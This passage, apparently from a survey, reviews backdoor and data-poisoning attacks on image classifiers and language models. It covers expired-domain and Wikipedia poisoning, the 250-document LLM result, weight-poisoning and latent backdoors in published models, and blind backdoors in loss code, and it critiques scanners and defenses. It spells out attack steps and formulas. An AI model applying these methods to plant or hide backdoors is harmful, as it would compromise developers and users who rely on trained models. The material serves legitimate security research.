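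The test was narrow because the noise changed each color value by at most 5 on a scale of 0 to 255, which left the test images nearly identical to the poisoned ones. A camera at a door takes a new photograph every time, and the lighting and the person's expression vary. The experiment doesn't show whether five copies of an old photograph would be enough to make the backdoor work on new ones.

A pattern key works on any face that carries it. The attacker blends a pattern k into photographs x of other people:

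x′ = α · k + (1 − α) · x

The pattern can cover the whole image, like a picture of Hello Kitty, or only the pixels of a pair of glasses. The blend ratio α can be low in the training images, where someone might look for tampering, and high when the attacker uses the backdoor. With purple sunglasses at α = 0.2 in training and α = 1 at test time, 57 poisoned images gave an attack success rate of over 90%. The paper's abstract rounds this to "around 50".

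The number of images needed depends heavily on the pattern. With 57 images, large black-framed glasses had a success rate of 7.25%, and the glasses in this test did not all pass 90% until the attack used 577 images. Chen and colleagues suggest that the sunglasses were easier to learn because they cover more of the face.

The researchers photographed five friends in real sunglasses and reading glasses, from five angles each. With the sunglasses, 40 poisoned images were enough for a 100% success rate on two friends, but the rate for the other three stayed below 100% even with 200 images. The reading glasses worked less well.

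Chen and colleagues claim to make the weakest assumptions in the poisoning literature, but their attacker still has to get a few dozen photographs with the wrong name on them into a company's private dataset. Companies usually label such data in-house, so they assume the attacker is either an insider on the data collection team, who would already have access, or an intruder. Most of the poisoned images in the experiment were made with photographs from the same collection of YouTube videos as the training set, which helped the attacker a little, although the researchers kept the two sets of images separate.

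### Poisoned images with correct labels

A photograph labeled with the wrong name can reveal the attack. Chen and colleagues tested a filter that ignored the labels and removed the 5% of images furthest from the average image, but it caught none of the poisoned ones. Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images from CIFAR-10, then used it to find images with improbable labels in a larger set of 50,000, of which 100 were poisoned. The 300 images with the least probable labels included about 20 of the poisoned ones, and a person could see that their labels were wrong.

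The researchers therefore looked for an attack in which every poisoned image has a correct label. The obvious method, adding the trigger only to images of the target class (such as real birds labeled "bird"), hardly works. Even with the trigger on a quarter of the target class, the success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten classes. The network can already recognize the birds by their shape, so learning the trigger barely lowers the loss. In *BadNets*, the poisoned images had wrong labels, which only the trigger could explain.

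Tsipras and colleagues solved this by making the birds harder to recognize before adding the trigger. They took a separately trained classifier with weights θ and searched near each image x for the version that gave the highest loss for the correct label y:

x_adv = argmax L(x′, y, θ), where ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

This is an adversarial example, except that the attacker puts it in the training set instead of showing it to a finished model. The researchers kept the change small by setting its limit, ε, to 300, which would be about 5 out of 255 per color value if the change were spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image. A person still sees a bird, but the details a network relies on now suggest something else, so the trigger becomes the easiest way to get the label right. After training, the loss on the poisoned images was low with the trigger and high without it, which supports this explanation.

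With 75 such images, the attack success rate was above 50% for half of the classes. A more realistic version, in which the trigger was faint and the developer randomly flipped and cropped the training images, needed about 300. Flipping and cropping are common practice and made a trigger in one corner almost useless, so the researchers put the trigger in all four corners.

The attacker no longer needs to control the labels, so an honest employee could label the images and accept them. But the attacker needs more knowledge. The main experiments assume that the attacker knows the network's structure and training procedure and has similar data. Chen and colleagues had ruled out such assumptions as unrealistic. Tsipras and colleagues reply that most developers use the same standard designs and that public datasets exist for most tasks. They also found that the attack still worked, though less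 well, when the attacker prepared the images with a different type of network and a different dataset.

### Expired domains and Wikipedia edits

Neither study explains how a stranger would get images into the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues looked at datasets so large that their publishers distribute only a list of web addresses and captions. One of them, LAION-400M, lists about 400 million images. Each user downloads the images from the original websites, possibly years after the list was compiled.

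By then, some of the domain names have expired, and anyone can buy them and put different images at the same addresses. The researchers call this split-view poisoning, because the dataset's compiler and its later users get different images from the same list. At 2023 prices, $60 would have bought control of about 40,000 images, or 0.01% of LAION-400M, for a year. An attacker doesn't need to break into the company that trains the model or work there. To find out whether people still downloaded such datasets, the researchers bought some of the expired domains and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

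The buyer of a domain can change the images but not the captions. To test whether this was enough to influence a model, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The attack made the model misclassify one chosen image in 60% of attempts. A variant made a filter for explicit content wrongly flag a chosen image more than 90% of the time. Neither result is a backdoor, because there was no trigger and the attack affected only the chosen image. The experiment shows that an outsider can obtain enough write access to influence a model, but it doesn't test whether they could use that access to plant a backdoor, as Chen and colleagues did.

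Wikipedia gives attackers a similar opportunity to poison text data. Developers train on snapshots of the encyclopedia, and volunteers usually revert vandalism within minutes, so a malicious edit made at a random time would rarely end up in a snapshot. But the English snapshots were started on the 1st and 20th of each month and copied articles in a predictable order, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when a given article would be copied, mostly to within about half an hour. An attacker could edit the article just before then, and the edit would stay in the snapshot even after a volunteer had reverted it. The researchers estimated from past edits that 6.5% of such attempts would succeed. They made no edits themselves, and acknowledge that Wikipedia's editing limits and bans would lower that rate.

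These figures describe the situation before the researchers warned the publishers. Six of the datasets then added hashes of the images, and the most popular download tool gained an option to check them. However, the check also rejects images that a website has merely resized. Of the 3.3 million images in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A user who runs the check loses most of the data, which is a strong incentive to turn it off. Three datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

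The researchers also looked for signs that someone had already used expired domains this way. In the two datasets they checked, the only suspicious case was a domain that now served advertisements. The study therefore provides good evidence about the attack's cost but little about how many people would attempt it. Neither method works against developers who collect all their own data.

### 250 documents

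Language models train largely on text from the public web. In earlier experiments, researchers assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of that text, such as 0.1%. Under this assumption, larger models are harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, fixed the number of poisoned documents instead. The researchers came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

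The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. In the standard setup, each model got about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per weight, a ratio that uses computing power efficiently. The smallest models therefore trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. For the two smaller sizes, the researchers also tried half and double that amount of text. They ran every setup with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, three times each.

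To make a poisoned document, the researchers took up to 1,000 characters from the start of an ordinary text, then added the trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets, followed by 400 to 900 random tokens. A model with the backdoor should write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. They chose gibberish because they could measure it without first training the model to follow instructions. They used perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict, and counted an increase of more than 50 after the trigger as a success.

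With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1% of the largest training set would have to write about 155,000 documents of the same length.

Training on 20 times more clean text doesn't dilute the poison's effect. The clean text almost never contains the trigger, so more of it probably does little to break the link between the trigger and the gibberish. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution.

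They checked the result with another backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German after three Latin-sounding words. They continued training Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion weights, from the halfway point of its training. At poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. The attack needed more examples when many fell into the same batch, perhaps because the model then took fewer separate training steps on poisoned data.

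Davies and Gal (2025), two of the study's authors, say in a summary that 250 documents can be enough "regardless of model size or training data volume". The experiments support this only for models with up to 13 billion weights. Anthropic is more careful in its own announcement, limiting the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes effects in this setup.

### Counts and percentages

The same pattern appears in fine-tuning, where datasets are much smaller. Souly and colleagues used OpenAI's public service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo with the German backdoor, on datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. At all three sizes, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate of over 80%. According to a formula they fitted to the results, a hundred times more clean data raises the number needed by only about five, although they warn that such formulas are sensitive to small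 changes in the data.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar number in a different setup. It fine-tuned models on 24,500 examples, 4,500 of which taught them to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, made the models comply with over 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger.

| Attack | Poisoned examples | Training set | Poisoned share |
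|---|---|---|---|
| One photograph, Chen and colleagues | 5 | about 600,000 images | 0.0008% |
| Purple sunglasses, Chen and colleagues | 57 | about 600,000 images | 0.01% |
| Correct labels and a faint trigger, Tsipras and colleagues | 300 | 50,000 images | 0.6% |
| Replaced web images without a trigger, Carlini and colleagues | 1,000 | about 400 million images | 0.00025% |
| Gibberish, smallest model, Souly and colleagues | 250 | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% |
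| Gibberish, largest model, Souly and colleagues | 250 | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% |
| German answers, small dataset, Souly and colleagues | 90 | 1,000 examples | 9% |
| German answers, large dataset, Souly and colleagues | 90 | 100,000 examples | 0.09% |
| Harmful answers, *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* | 90 | 24,500 examples | 0.37% |

The count is a better measure of the attacker's work, since each document or photograph takes effort to make and place. The German backdoor took the same work whether the poisoned share was 9% or 0.09%. A defender's chance of finding the poison by inspecting the data depends more on the percentage. If the ordinary documents in the largest training set were as long as the poisoned ones, about one in 620,000 would be poisoned, and someone who read 10,000 at random would have a 1.6% chance of finding one.

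A percentage can also mislead because it depends on the denominator. Fifty-seven photographs are about 0.01% of a dataset of 600,000, but the average person in that dataset had only about 470 images, so the poisoned ones would make up about 11% of those under the target's name. The training procedure drew equal numbers of images for each person, which preserved that share. Similarly, the 300 correctly labeled images of Tsipras and colleagues are 0.6% of the dataset but 6% of the target class. A defender who checks one class at a time therefore has a much better chance of finding the poisoned images than their share of the whole dataset suggests.

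The number of poisoned examples a backdoor needs varies. When Souly and colleagues changed the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, the number needed for the German backdoor ranged from 20 to 90. *BadNets* poisoned at least 10% of its digit images, but when Tsipras and colleagues repeated its method on CIFAR-10, about 75 mislabeled images, or 0.15% of the training set, were enough.

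### What later training removes

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a language model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests before they release it. An attacker who only writes web pages has no control over this stage. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive it, but they ran a small simulation with the German backdoor, training the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. The success rate fell to almost zero in Pythia, and 100 examples were enough to bring it below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. This test favors the defender because the new examples directly opposed the attacker's chosen behavior, and a developer who doesn't know about the backdoor might not include any.

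Other results on whether backdoors survive further training are mixed. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) cites earlier research in which backdoors from pretraining survived fine-tuning at poisoning rates of 0.01% to 0.1%. According to Souly and colleagues, backdoors that produced gibberish survived in earlier work of this kind, but those that unlocked harmful answers mostly did not. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, further training on clean pairs of preferred and rejected answers deactivated a backdoor planted during fine-tuning.

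*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) objects that gibberish is very different from the behavior a serious attacker would want, such as sending out private data. It also notes that the largest model in the 250-document study was much smaller than the leading models. Both points are fair. Producing random text after a trigger is about the simplest thing a model could learn, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behavior would take more documents.

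In October 2026, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tested a backdoor that would be more useful to an attacker, in models that turn requests into computer commands. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the trigger still produced the attacker's output after the full course of clean fine-tuning in models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights. Without the trigger, that output appeared in at most 0.06% of samples. Poisoned documents written to a different design left a much weaker backdoor.

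This answers part of the objection about complexity, but it requires much more poisoned data. If the smaller of these two models had trained on 20 tokens per weight, 0.1% of its training data would be 34 million tokens, about 80 times as many as the 250 documents contained.

If an estimated 6.5% of well-timed Wikipedia edits end up in a snapshot, an outsider would need about 3,800 attempts to place 250 documents. That is a lot of vandalism, but a patient group with many accounts could conceivably do it. Poisoning a fixed percentage of a dataset would take far more. Souly and colleagues cite a calculation that 6.5% of Wikipedia would make up about 0.27% of Dolma, a public dataset for training language models. To reach 0.1% of Dolma, an attacker would therefore have to vandalize more than a third of Wikipedia around the time of a single snapshot. An attacker could instead publish the text on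 their own websites, but would then have to guess which pages the next dataset will include.

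## Backdoored pretrained models on public download sites

An attacker who publishes a finished model controls every weight until its release, whereas someone who poisons web pages has no influence on how a developer trains the model. But an attacker who publishes a model can't control what users do with it afterwards. Many users fine-tune it, which can erase the backdoor. They often replace the last layer when they do, which may remove the attacker's target label. In the Swedish road-sign test in *BadNets*, the backdoor survived retraining only as a drop in accuracy on images containing the trigger.

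Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, write the attacker's problem as a search for the weights

θ_P = arg min L_P(FT(θ))

Here FT is the user's fine-tuning, and L_P is a loss that is low when the fine-tuned model gives the target label on triggered inputs. The fine-tuned model must also keep its accuracy on clean inputs. The attacker must choose θ without running FT, because they don't know the user's settings and may not know the data or even the task.

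Many developers would be exposed to such an attack. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Reuse Attacks on Deep Learning Systems*, found 16,167 machine learning projects that were active on GitHub in 2016, of which 2,220 used at least one of five popular pretrained image networks. They also point out that developers often install updates to a pretrained model without examining them, so an attacker can reach a project years after it started.

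### One patient's photograph

Ji and colleagues divide an image classifier into two parts. A feature extractor turns the image into a list of numbers, called features, and a smaller classifier turns the features into a label. The attacker publishes the extractor. The user adds a classifier and trains either the classifier alone or both parts together.

The trigger is one specific image, such as a photograph of the attacker or of one patient's skin, so the attack resembles the single-photograph attack by Chen and colleagues. The attacker needs this image and one reference image from the class they want the model to assign it to. They don't need the user's data, and they don't need to know the number of classes, the classifier's design or how the user will train it.

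The attack changes some of the weights in one layer:

1. Make noisy copies of both images, with the noise mostly in the parts that matter least to the original network.
2. Run the copies through the extractor and score each feature by its mean divided by its standard deviation, s_i = μ_i/σ_i. A feature with a large score is strong and stable across the copies, so a classifier will probably rely on it.
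3. Find the weights that strongly affect the high-scoring features of the trigger image but hardly affect those of the reference image.
4. Adjust these weights so that the trigger image's features become more like the reference image's, and repeat from step 2 until they stop changing.

The attacker has no other images from the user's task, so they use the effect on the reference image to roughly estimate the damage to the rest.

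In one test, the user fine-tuned an ImageNet network to sort 3,239 pictures of skin lesions into three types of disease. The attacker wanted one patient's picture to get a particular wrong diagnosis. With suitable settings, the attack worked for 98% of the pictures the researchers tried, and accuracy on other skin pictures differed by 0.3 percentage points from that of the version without the backdoor. The success rate settled at around 96% after 400 or more passes over the user's data, and ranged from 80% to 99% across different classifier designs. Ji and colleagues attribute these results to the size of the networks, which have so many weights that an attacker can change the output for one input without changing the others.

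The attacker here knows very little about the user's task, but still has to guess that it will include the desired class. Both images also came from the same archive as the user's training data, which made the attack easier. Like Chen and colleagues, the researchers tested the backdoor only on the original picture and altered copies of it, not on a new photograph.

### A backdoor for a label that doesn't exist yet

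In *Regula Sub-rosa*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) wanted a trigger that works on any image. They call the downloaded model the teacher and the user's fine-tuned version the student. In their example, an attacker alters a public face recognition network so that it represents anyone with a certain tattoo much as it would Elon Musk, even though Musk isn't one of the people it can identify. This "latent backdoor" has no effect until a company, such as Tesla, builds a student that has to recognize Musk, and the company's own training connects the trigger to his name.

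It relies on users who leave the early layers unchanged, or frozen, as in the Swedish road-sign test, and train only the last one or two. The attacker picks a layer K that the user will probably freeze, then proceeds as follows:

1. Collect some images of the target person and a larger set of other people, and temporarily retrain the teacher to recognize the target.
2. Compute a trigger that makes any image produce nearly the same values at layer K as the target's images do.
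3. Retrain the teacher to bring these values even closer together while keeping it accurate on ordinary images.
4. Put back the teacher's original last layer, which removes the target's name from the list of labels.
5. Publish the teacher with the advice to freeze at least the first K layers.

The loss in step 3 is

loss = L(F(x), y) + λ · D(F_K(T(x)), φ)

The first term is the ordinary training loss. In the second, F_K(T(x)) is the output of layer K for an image with the trigger, φ is the typical output of that layer for the target, D is the mean squared difference between them, and λ sets how much this term counts.

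If the user follows the advice, the layers up to K never change, and they produce nearly the same output for a stranger with the trigger as for the real target. However the user trains the remaining layers, they will misidentify the stranger as the target more reliably as they get better at recognizing the target.

Yao and colleagues tested the attack on four tasks. In the iris task, the teacher was a face recognition network and the student identified people by their irises.

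| Student's task | Images of the target | Success rate | Success rate with one image | Clean accuracy, honest teacher | Clean accuracy, backdoored teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 45 | 96.6% | 46.6% | 96.0% | 97.3% |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 100% | 70.1% | 84.7% | 85.6% |
| Faces | 45 | 100% | 92.4% | 97.4% | 91.8% |
| Irises | 3 | 100% | 78.6% | 90.4% | 90.8% |

The researchers say the students' clean accuracy is comparable to that of students with an honest teacher. This is true for three tasks, but the face recognition student lost 5.6 points, and a user who also tried the honest network would notice the drop.

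The attack also worked when the attacker's pictures came from a different source than the user's. With smartphone photographs of US stop signs, the success rate was 100%. In another test, the attacker wanted to be mistaken for a future US president, without knowing who that would be. The researchers used Google to find ten pictures of each of nine leading politicians. A backdoor for one politician worked 99.8% of the time. When they put backdoors for all nine into the same teacher, the success rate was still 60%.

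This attacker must know more about the later task than the attacker in the skin lesion test did. They have to guess a class the user will add, get at least one picture of it, collect other pictures of a similar kind, and predict which layers the user will freeze. They also can't freely choose what the trigger looks like, since random patterns worked less than 20% of the time.

The attack's weakest point is the guess about which layers the user will freeze. In the face network, the researchers put the backdoor in layer 14 of 16. When the user trained any earlier layer too, the success rate fell to 0%. Placing the backdoor much earlier made the attack far less effective, at least with the computing power the researchers had. A user who trains more layers than the attacker advises can therefore remove the backdoor without knowing it is there. Yao and colleagues reply that people use pretrained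 models because they have little data, and that training more layers on little data lowers accuracy. The attack is therefore most dangerous to users with the smallest datasets. Yao and colleagues also cite tutorials for Google's and Facebook's software that recommend training only the last layer.

Other defenses did worse. Fine-pruning reduced the success rate only when it also removed most of the student's accuracy. Blurring the images enough to bring the success rate below 20% also brought accuracy below 65%. Wang and colleagues' search for small triggers can't work on the teacher, because the teacher has no label for the target. On the student, the search recovered a pattern quite unlike the real trigger.

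### Trigger words in a language model

Kurita and colleagues planted a backdoor in BERT, a Google language model that developers adapt to tasks such as spam filtering. Developers usually train all of BERT's weights when they adapt it, so the attack couldn't rely on frozen layers. The triggers were five rare letter combinations, including "cf" and "bb". After the attack, adding "cf" to a scathing film review raised the model's confidence that the review was positive from 0.10% to 100%.

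The method starts from what one step of fine-tuning does to the backdoor. If η is the learning rate, the step changes the backdoor loss by about

−η · ∇L_P · ∇L_FT

The two gradients, ∇L_P and ∇L_FT, list how fast the backdoor loss and the user's loss rise as each weight increases. The dot between them means multiplying them weight by weight and adding up the results. If the sum is positive, a step that helps the user's task also strengthens the backdoor. If it is negative, the step weakens the backdoor. Kurita and colleagues therefore train the published weights with a loss that penalizes negative sums:

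L_P + λ · max(0, −∇L_P · ∇L_FT)

This requires an estimate of the user's loss, so the attacker needs either the data the user will fine-tune on or a similar dataset.

They add a second technique, embedding surgery. BERT stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each word. Before training the backdoor, the attacker replaces the embeddings of the trigger words with the average embedding of ten words that strongly suggest the target label, such as "great" and "amazing". Fine-tuning hardly changes the embedding of a word that doesn't occur in the user's data. Backdoors with unusual words lasted longer in federated learning for the same reason.

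The researchers tested the combined method with two fine-tuning settings. The usual one used a learning rate of 0.00002 and batches of 32 texts, and the harsher one used a learning rate of 0.00005 and batches of eight.

| Task | Attacker's data | Success, usual settings | Success, harsher settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | The user's dataset | 100% | 63.1% |
| Film reviews | Other reviews | 100% | 50.0% to 55.8% |
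| Toxic comments | The user's dataset | 100% | 100% |
| Toxic comments | Other comments | 96.7% to 100% | 81.7% to 91.3% |
| Spam | The user's dataset | 57.8% | not reported |
| Spam | Other emails | 60.5% | not reported |

With the usual settings, film reviews were so easy to attack that the precautions were mostly unnecessary. Simply training BERT on poisoned examples, as in *BadNets*, also succeeded every time in three of the four tests. In the fourth, where the attacker had reviews from the film site IMDb, simple poisoning succeeded 14.5% of the time and the new method 100%. The difference was clearer with the harsher settings, where simple poisoning succeeded between 10% and 40% of the time.

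The learning rate mattered more than the batch size. Raising it alone cut the attack's success rate on film reviews to 65%, while smaller batches alone left it at 99.7%. This may be partly because the formula for one step is an approximation that gets worse as steps get larger. Kurita and colleagues suggest a high learning rate as a defense, though it lowers accuracy somewhat. A BERT without a backdoor got 92.9% of clean reviews right with the usual settings and 90.9% with the harsher ones.

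Spam detection was the hardest task to attack, even with 30 trigger words in each email. Kurita and colleagues think this is because the signs of spam are too strong for a few odd words to outweigh. When the attacker had only emails from outside the user's dataset, the spam filter's score on clean emails (an average over both classes, from 0 to 100) also fell from 99.0 to 68.8, too low for any user to keep the filter. The paper's claim that the attack can succeed without the user's dataset is therefore true of reviews and comments, but not of spam.

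Another test used the names of five technology companies, including Airbnb and Nvidia, as triggers. The success rate was again 100%, but this time the attacker had the user's dataset. A company could in principle use such a backdoor to make other people's software rate any text that mentions it as positive, without anyone having to add a strange word to the text.

### What attackers have put on download sites

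Kurita and colleagues suggest that an attacker could get people to use poisoned weights by presenting them as a copy of a well-known model or as a version adapted to a special field. Huynh and Hardouin, of the company Mithril Security, tried the first approach in *PoisonGPT* in 2023 to draw attention to the risks of downloading language models. They edited GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, and uploaded it to Hugging Face, the most prominent site for sharing models. According to the AI Incident Database, the account was called EleuterAI, without the "h", and the model generated the claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first person on the moon.

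The researchers used Rank-One Model Editing, a method for changing a model's answers about a particular subject, according to Tech Newsday's *Mithril Security employs AI model to spread misinformation* (2023). Huynh and Hardouin report that the model performed normally on other tasks and that standard benchmarks didn't reveal the change. PoisonGPT is close to a semantic backdoor, with a question about the moon landing as the trigger. It also didn't have to survive fine-tuning, since people can use a language model like this one as it is. The demonstration shows that someone could upload such a model, but not that many people would pick it over the real one.

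Other cases on these sites involve harmful code instead of altered weights. Some formats for storing models, such as Python's pickle, can contain instructions that run when the computer opens the file. A model repository can also include ordinary programs. The blog AI Shield Daily (2026) describes a malicious repository on Hugging Face with instructions that users must run a file called loader.py directly. Researchers at the security company HiddenLayer noted that this bypassed the normal way of loading a model. Such code attacks the user's machine without relying on the weights or the user's task, and fine-tuning can't undo it.

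*Model Namespace Reuse*, a 2025 report by the Unit 42 team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a way to take over a trusted name on Hugging Face. Programs often fetch a model from the site by its author and title alone. If the author deletes the account, someone else can register the same name and upload a different model under the same title, which those programs will then download. This resembles buying an expired domain to change the images in a dataset. If the author has moved the model to a new account, the site normally redirects requests there, but SC Media reports that the redirect stops once someone re-registers the old account and uploads a model with the old title. Because the old address keeps working, users have little reason to notice the change.

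Unit 42 re-registered some abandoned names to show that the method works, and also found abandoned models in the catalogs of Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. In its demonstration, it delivered a reverse shell, a program that gives an attacker remote control of a machine. It could have used the same access to deliver backdoored weights instead.

None of these cases is a learned backdoor that a real attacker put on a download site. PoisonGPT is the only one in which the harm came from the weights, and its makers announced what they had done. The absence of a real attack among these cases is weak evidence that such backdoors are rare. Security companies know how to look for malicious code, which has to do something on the victim's machine. A backdoored model gives normal answers until someone uses the trigger, so if an attacker had published one and used it sparingly, there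 might be no incident to report.

Someone who broke into a download site could alter the models of honest publishers. After an intrusion in July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* adds that the company found no unauthorized changes to repositories, but warns that this doesn't prove the intruders lacked the access to make them.

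### Checking where a model came from

Checking hashes, which Kurita and colleagues also recommend, guards against swapped files but not against a dishonest publisher. If a user had taken PoisonGPT's hash from the EleuterAI page, it would have matched the altered file. A digital signature would have helped only a user who knew that the real group's name is spelled "EleutherAI" and checked for that group's key.

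OODA Loop's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* reports that security experts advise pinning models to a specific commit and keeping copies in a trusted place to guard against reused names. With pinning, the program requests one recorded version of the repository instead of the current one, so a new owner of the account can't pass off a different model as that version. Users have to do this themselves, as with the hash checks in the Caffe Model Zoo, which few people seem to have made.

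Provenance can also mean a record of how a model was made, including the data, the code and the starting model. Huynh and Hardouin wanted users to be able to trace a language model's origins in this sense. A signature on the finished file doesn't provide such a record. If a publisher unknowingly fine-tuned a backdoored teacher model and signed the result, every hash would still match.

### Scanning the weights for backdoors

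If the publisher may be dishonest or mistaken, somebody has to test the model itself. Kurita and colleagues propose a simple test for text classifiers that adds each word in the vocabulary to a set of sample texts and counts how often it changes the label. Rare words with a strong effect are suspicious. The trigger words stood out in the review and comment classifiers, but less clearly in the spam filter. The test would miss a trigger made of several words.

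A language model that writes free text is harder to test because there is no short list of labels to check. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner based on two observations. Backdoored language models tend to memorize the examples used to poison them, so a tester can get a model to reproduce parts of those examples, possibly including the trigger. The trigger also causes unusual patterns in the model's output probabilities and in its attention heads, the parts that determine which earlier words influence the next one. The scanner can use these patterns to identify the trigger in the recovered text.

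The researchers work at Microsoft, which claims a low false positive rate for the scanner (The Hacker News, 2026). *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 models poisoned with fixed-output backdoors and flagged none of 13 clean ones. When the backdoor made models write insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next, the scanner recovered a working trigger in most of six models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. The paper also cautions that the method may miss triggers that depend on context, and backdoors trained not to react to inputs that nearly match the trigger. An attacker who has read about the scanner could deliberately use both.

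Correctly detecting backdoor-like behavior in a model doesn't prove that someone attacked it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that harmless failures in building a model can also produce such behavior.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) instead looks at how fine-tuning changed a model's weights. Its method scores each model and flags any that score higher than clean models do. It caught every backdoor in the study, but in one test it also flagged two of six clean models because their makers had used a quarter of the usual learning rate. Adjusting for the overall size of the weight changes removed both false alarms and still caught all 50 backdoored models in that test. The gap between backdoored and clean models was narrower on Qwen, a family of Chinese models, than on the small model used to develop the method, and the threshold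 for Qwen came from a single clean model. People who publish fine-tuned models use many different learning rates, so a threshold that depends on the learning rate needs to be based on far more than one clean model.

Another scanner is designed to work without a clean copy for comparison. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) first tested it on three backdoored and five clean models. The test was small, and it was uneven because some of the backdoored models came with a reference copy and none of the clean ones did. During development, the scanner raised false alarms over a harmless tutorial on base64, a common way to encode data as text, and over strings that clean models had produced. It can also label a clean model "suspicious" if it finds an oddity that it can't connect to a harmful action.

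A user can also monitor a model's answers instead of scanning the model beforehand. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) reports 92.5% accuracy and no false positives for a monitor that looks for shifts in the meaning of a model's answers and checks its answers to test questions against a baseline. All the errors must therefore have been backdoored answers that the monitor missed. If half of the answers tested were backdoored, it missed 15% of them. The study tested one backdoored model and left larger models and other kinds of backdoor to future work.

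The small number of clean models tested is a serious limitation for screening a whole download site. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still pass 13 in a row about once in 18 tries, so Microsoft's result doesn't rule out a rate that high. Even 1% could be too high. If a site had 10,000 models, ten of them backdoored, a scanner that finds 88% of backdoors and wrongly flags 1% of clean models would flag about nine backdoored models and 100 clean ones. Someone would then have to tell them apart.

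## Blind backdoors: changing the training code alone

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov designed a backdoor attack that changes only the part of the training code that computes the loss. They call it blind because the attacker never sees the training data, the running program or the finished model. The attack can affect a company that trains its own model on its own data, because the training program usually contains a lot of code that other people wrote. Such a company would otherwise have little reason to scan the model for backdoors, since no outsider has handled the data or the weights.

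### The criticism of earlier attacks

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov argue that earlier attacks are poorly suited to targeting a company like this. Data poisoning fails if the data is trusted, made in-house or otherwise hard to change. Trojaning and model replacement need an attacker who controls training and can see the resulting model, or who changes the model while it is running. Chen and colleagues had raised a similar objection in 2017 to assuming that the attacker has access to the model.

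Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also question whether the earlier attacks achieve enough to justify the access they require. An adversarial patch, which is a universal adversarial perturbation confined to one part of the image, makes an unmodified classifier give the attacker's label to any image containing it. A backdoor triggered by a pixel pattern has the same effect, but the attacker must first change the model. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call this a "strictly inferior threat model".

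Saying that adversarial examples have "the same effect" as backdoors is too strong. In the trojaning experiments on faces, a trigger supported by altered weights worked far more often than a pattern computed for the unmodified network. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov list other advantages of backdoors. A trigger can be as small as one pixel, and a semantic backdoor doesn't require access to the input. A backdoor can also switch a model to a different task. An adversarial example can do this too, but the one they cite covered almost 90% of the image.

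"Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models" compares types of attack and credits only the blind attack with complex behavior and with triggers that nobody has to add to the input. But these advantages come from the attacker's choice of trigger and label, not from changing the code. Someone who could add film reviews to a training set could label every review that mentions a certain director as positive, and the model would probably learn the same backdoor. The comparison covers the attacks published by then and doesn't establish what an attacker could do with each kind of access.

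### A second objective in the loss

The attacker's code computes the usual loss on each batch of images, but it also copies the images in memory, adds the trigger to the copies, gives them the target label and computes a second loss. It then returns a combination of the two:

loss = α₀ · L_main + α₁ · L_backdoor

The rest of the program adjusts the weights to lower this number, as it would with any loss. The effect is similar to that of the poisoned copies in *BadNets*, but the stored dataset never changes, so inspecting it won't reveal the backdoor. The attacker has to know the task, the likely kinds of network and roughly what the data looks like. For example, a white pixel would be a poor trigger for photographs of the Arctic, which already contain many white pixels.

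Choosing the coefficients α₀ and α₁ is difficult. If α₁ is too small, the model doesn't learn the backdoor, and if it is too large, the model gets worse at its main task. The right values depend on the data and the network. The hired trainer in *BadNets* could try several values and keep the best model, but a blind attacker can't measure the results or change the coefficients once the code is in use. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov add that there may be no fixed pair of values that works best for two conflicting objectives.

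Their code therefore calculates the coefficients during training, with an existing method called the Multiple Gradient Descent Algorithm. Let g₀ and g₁ be the gradients of the two losses. The algorithm picks the coefficients that minimize

‖α₀ · g₀ + α₁ · g₁‖²

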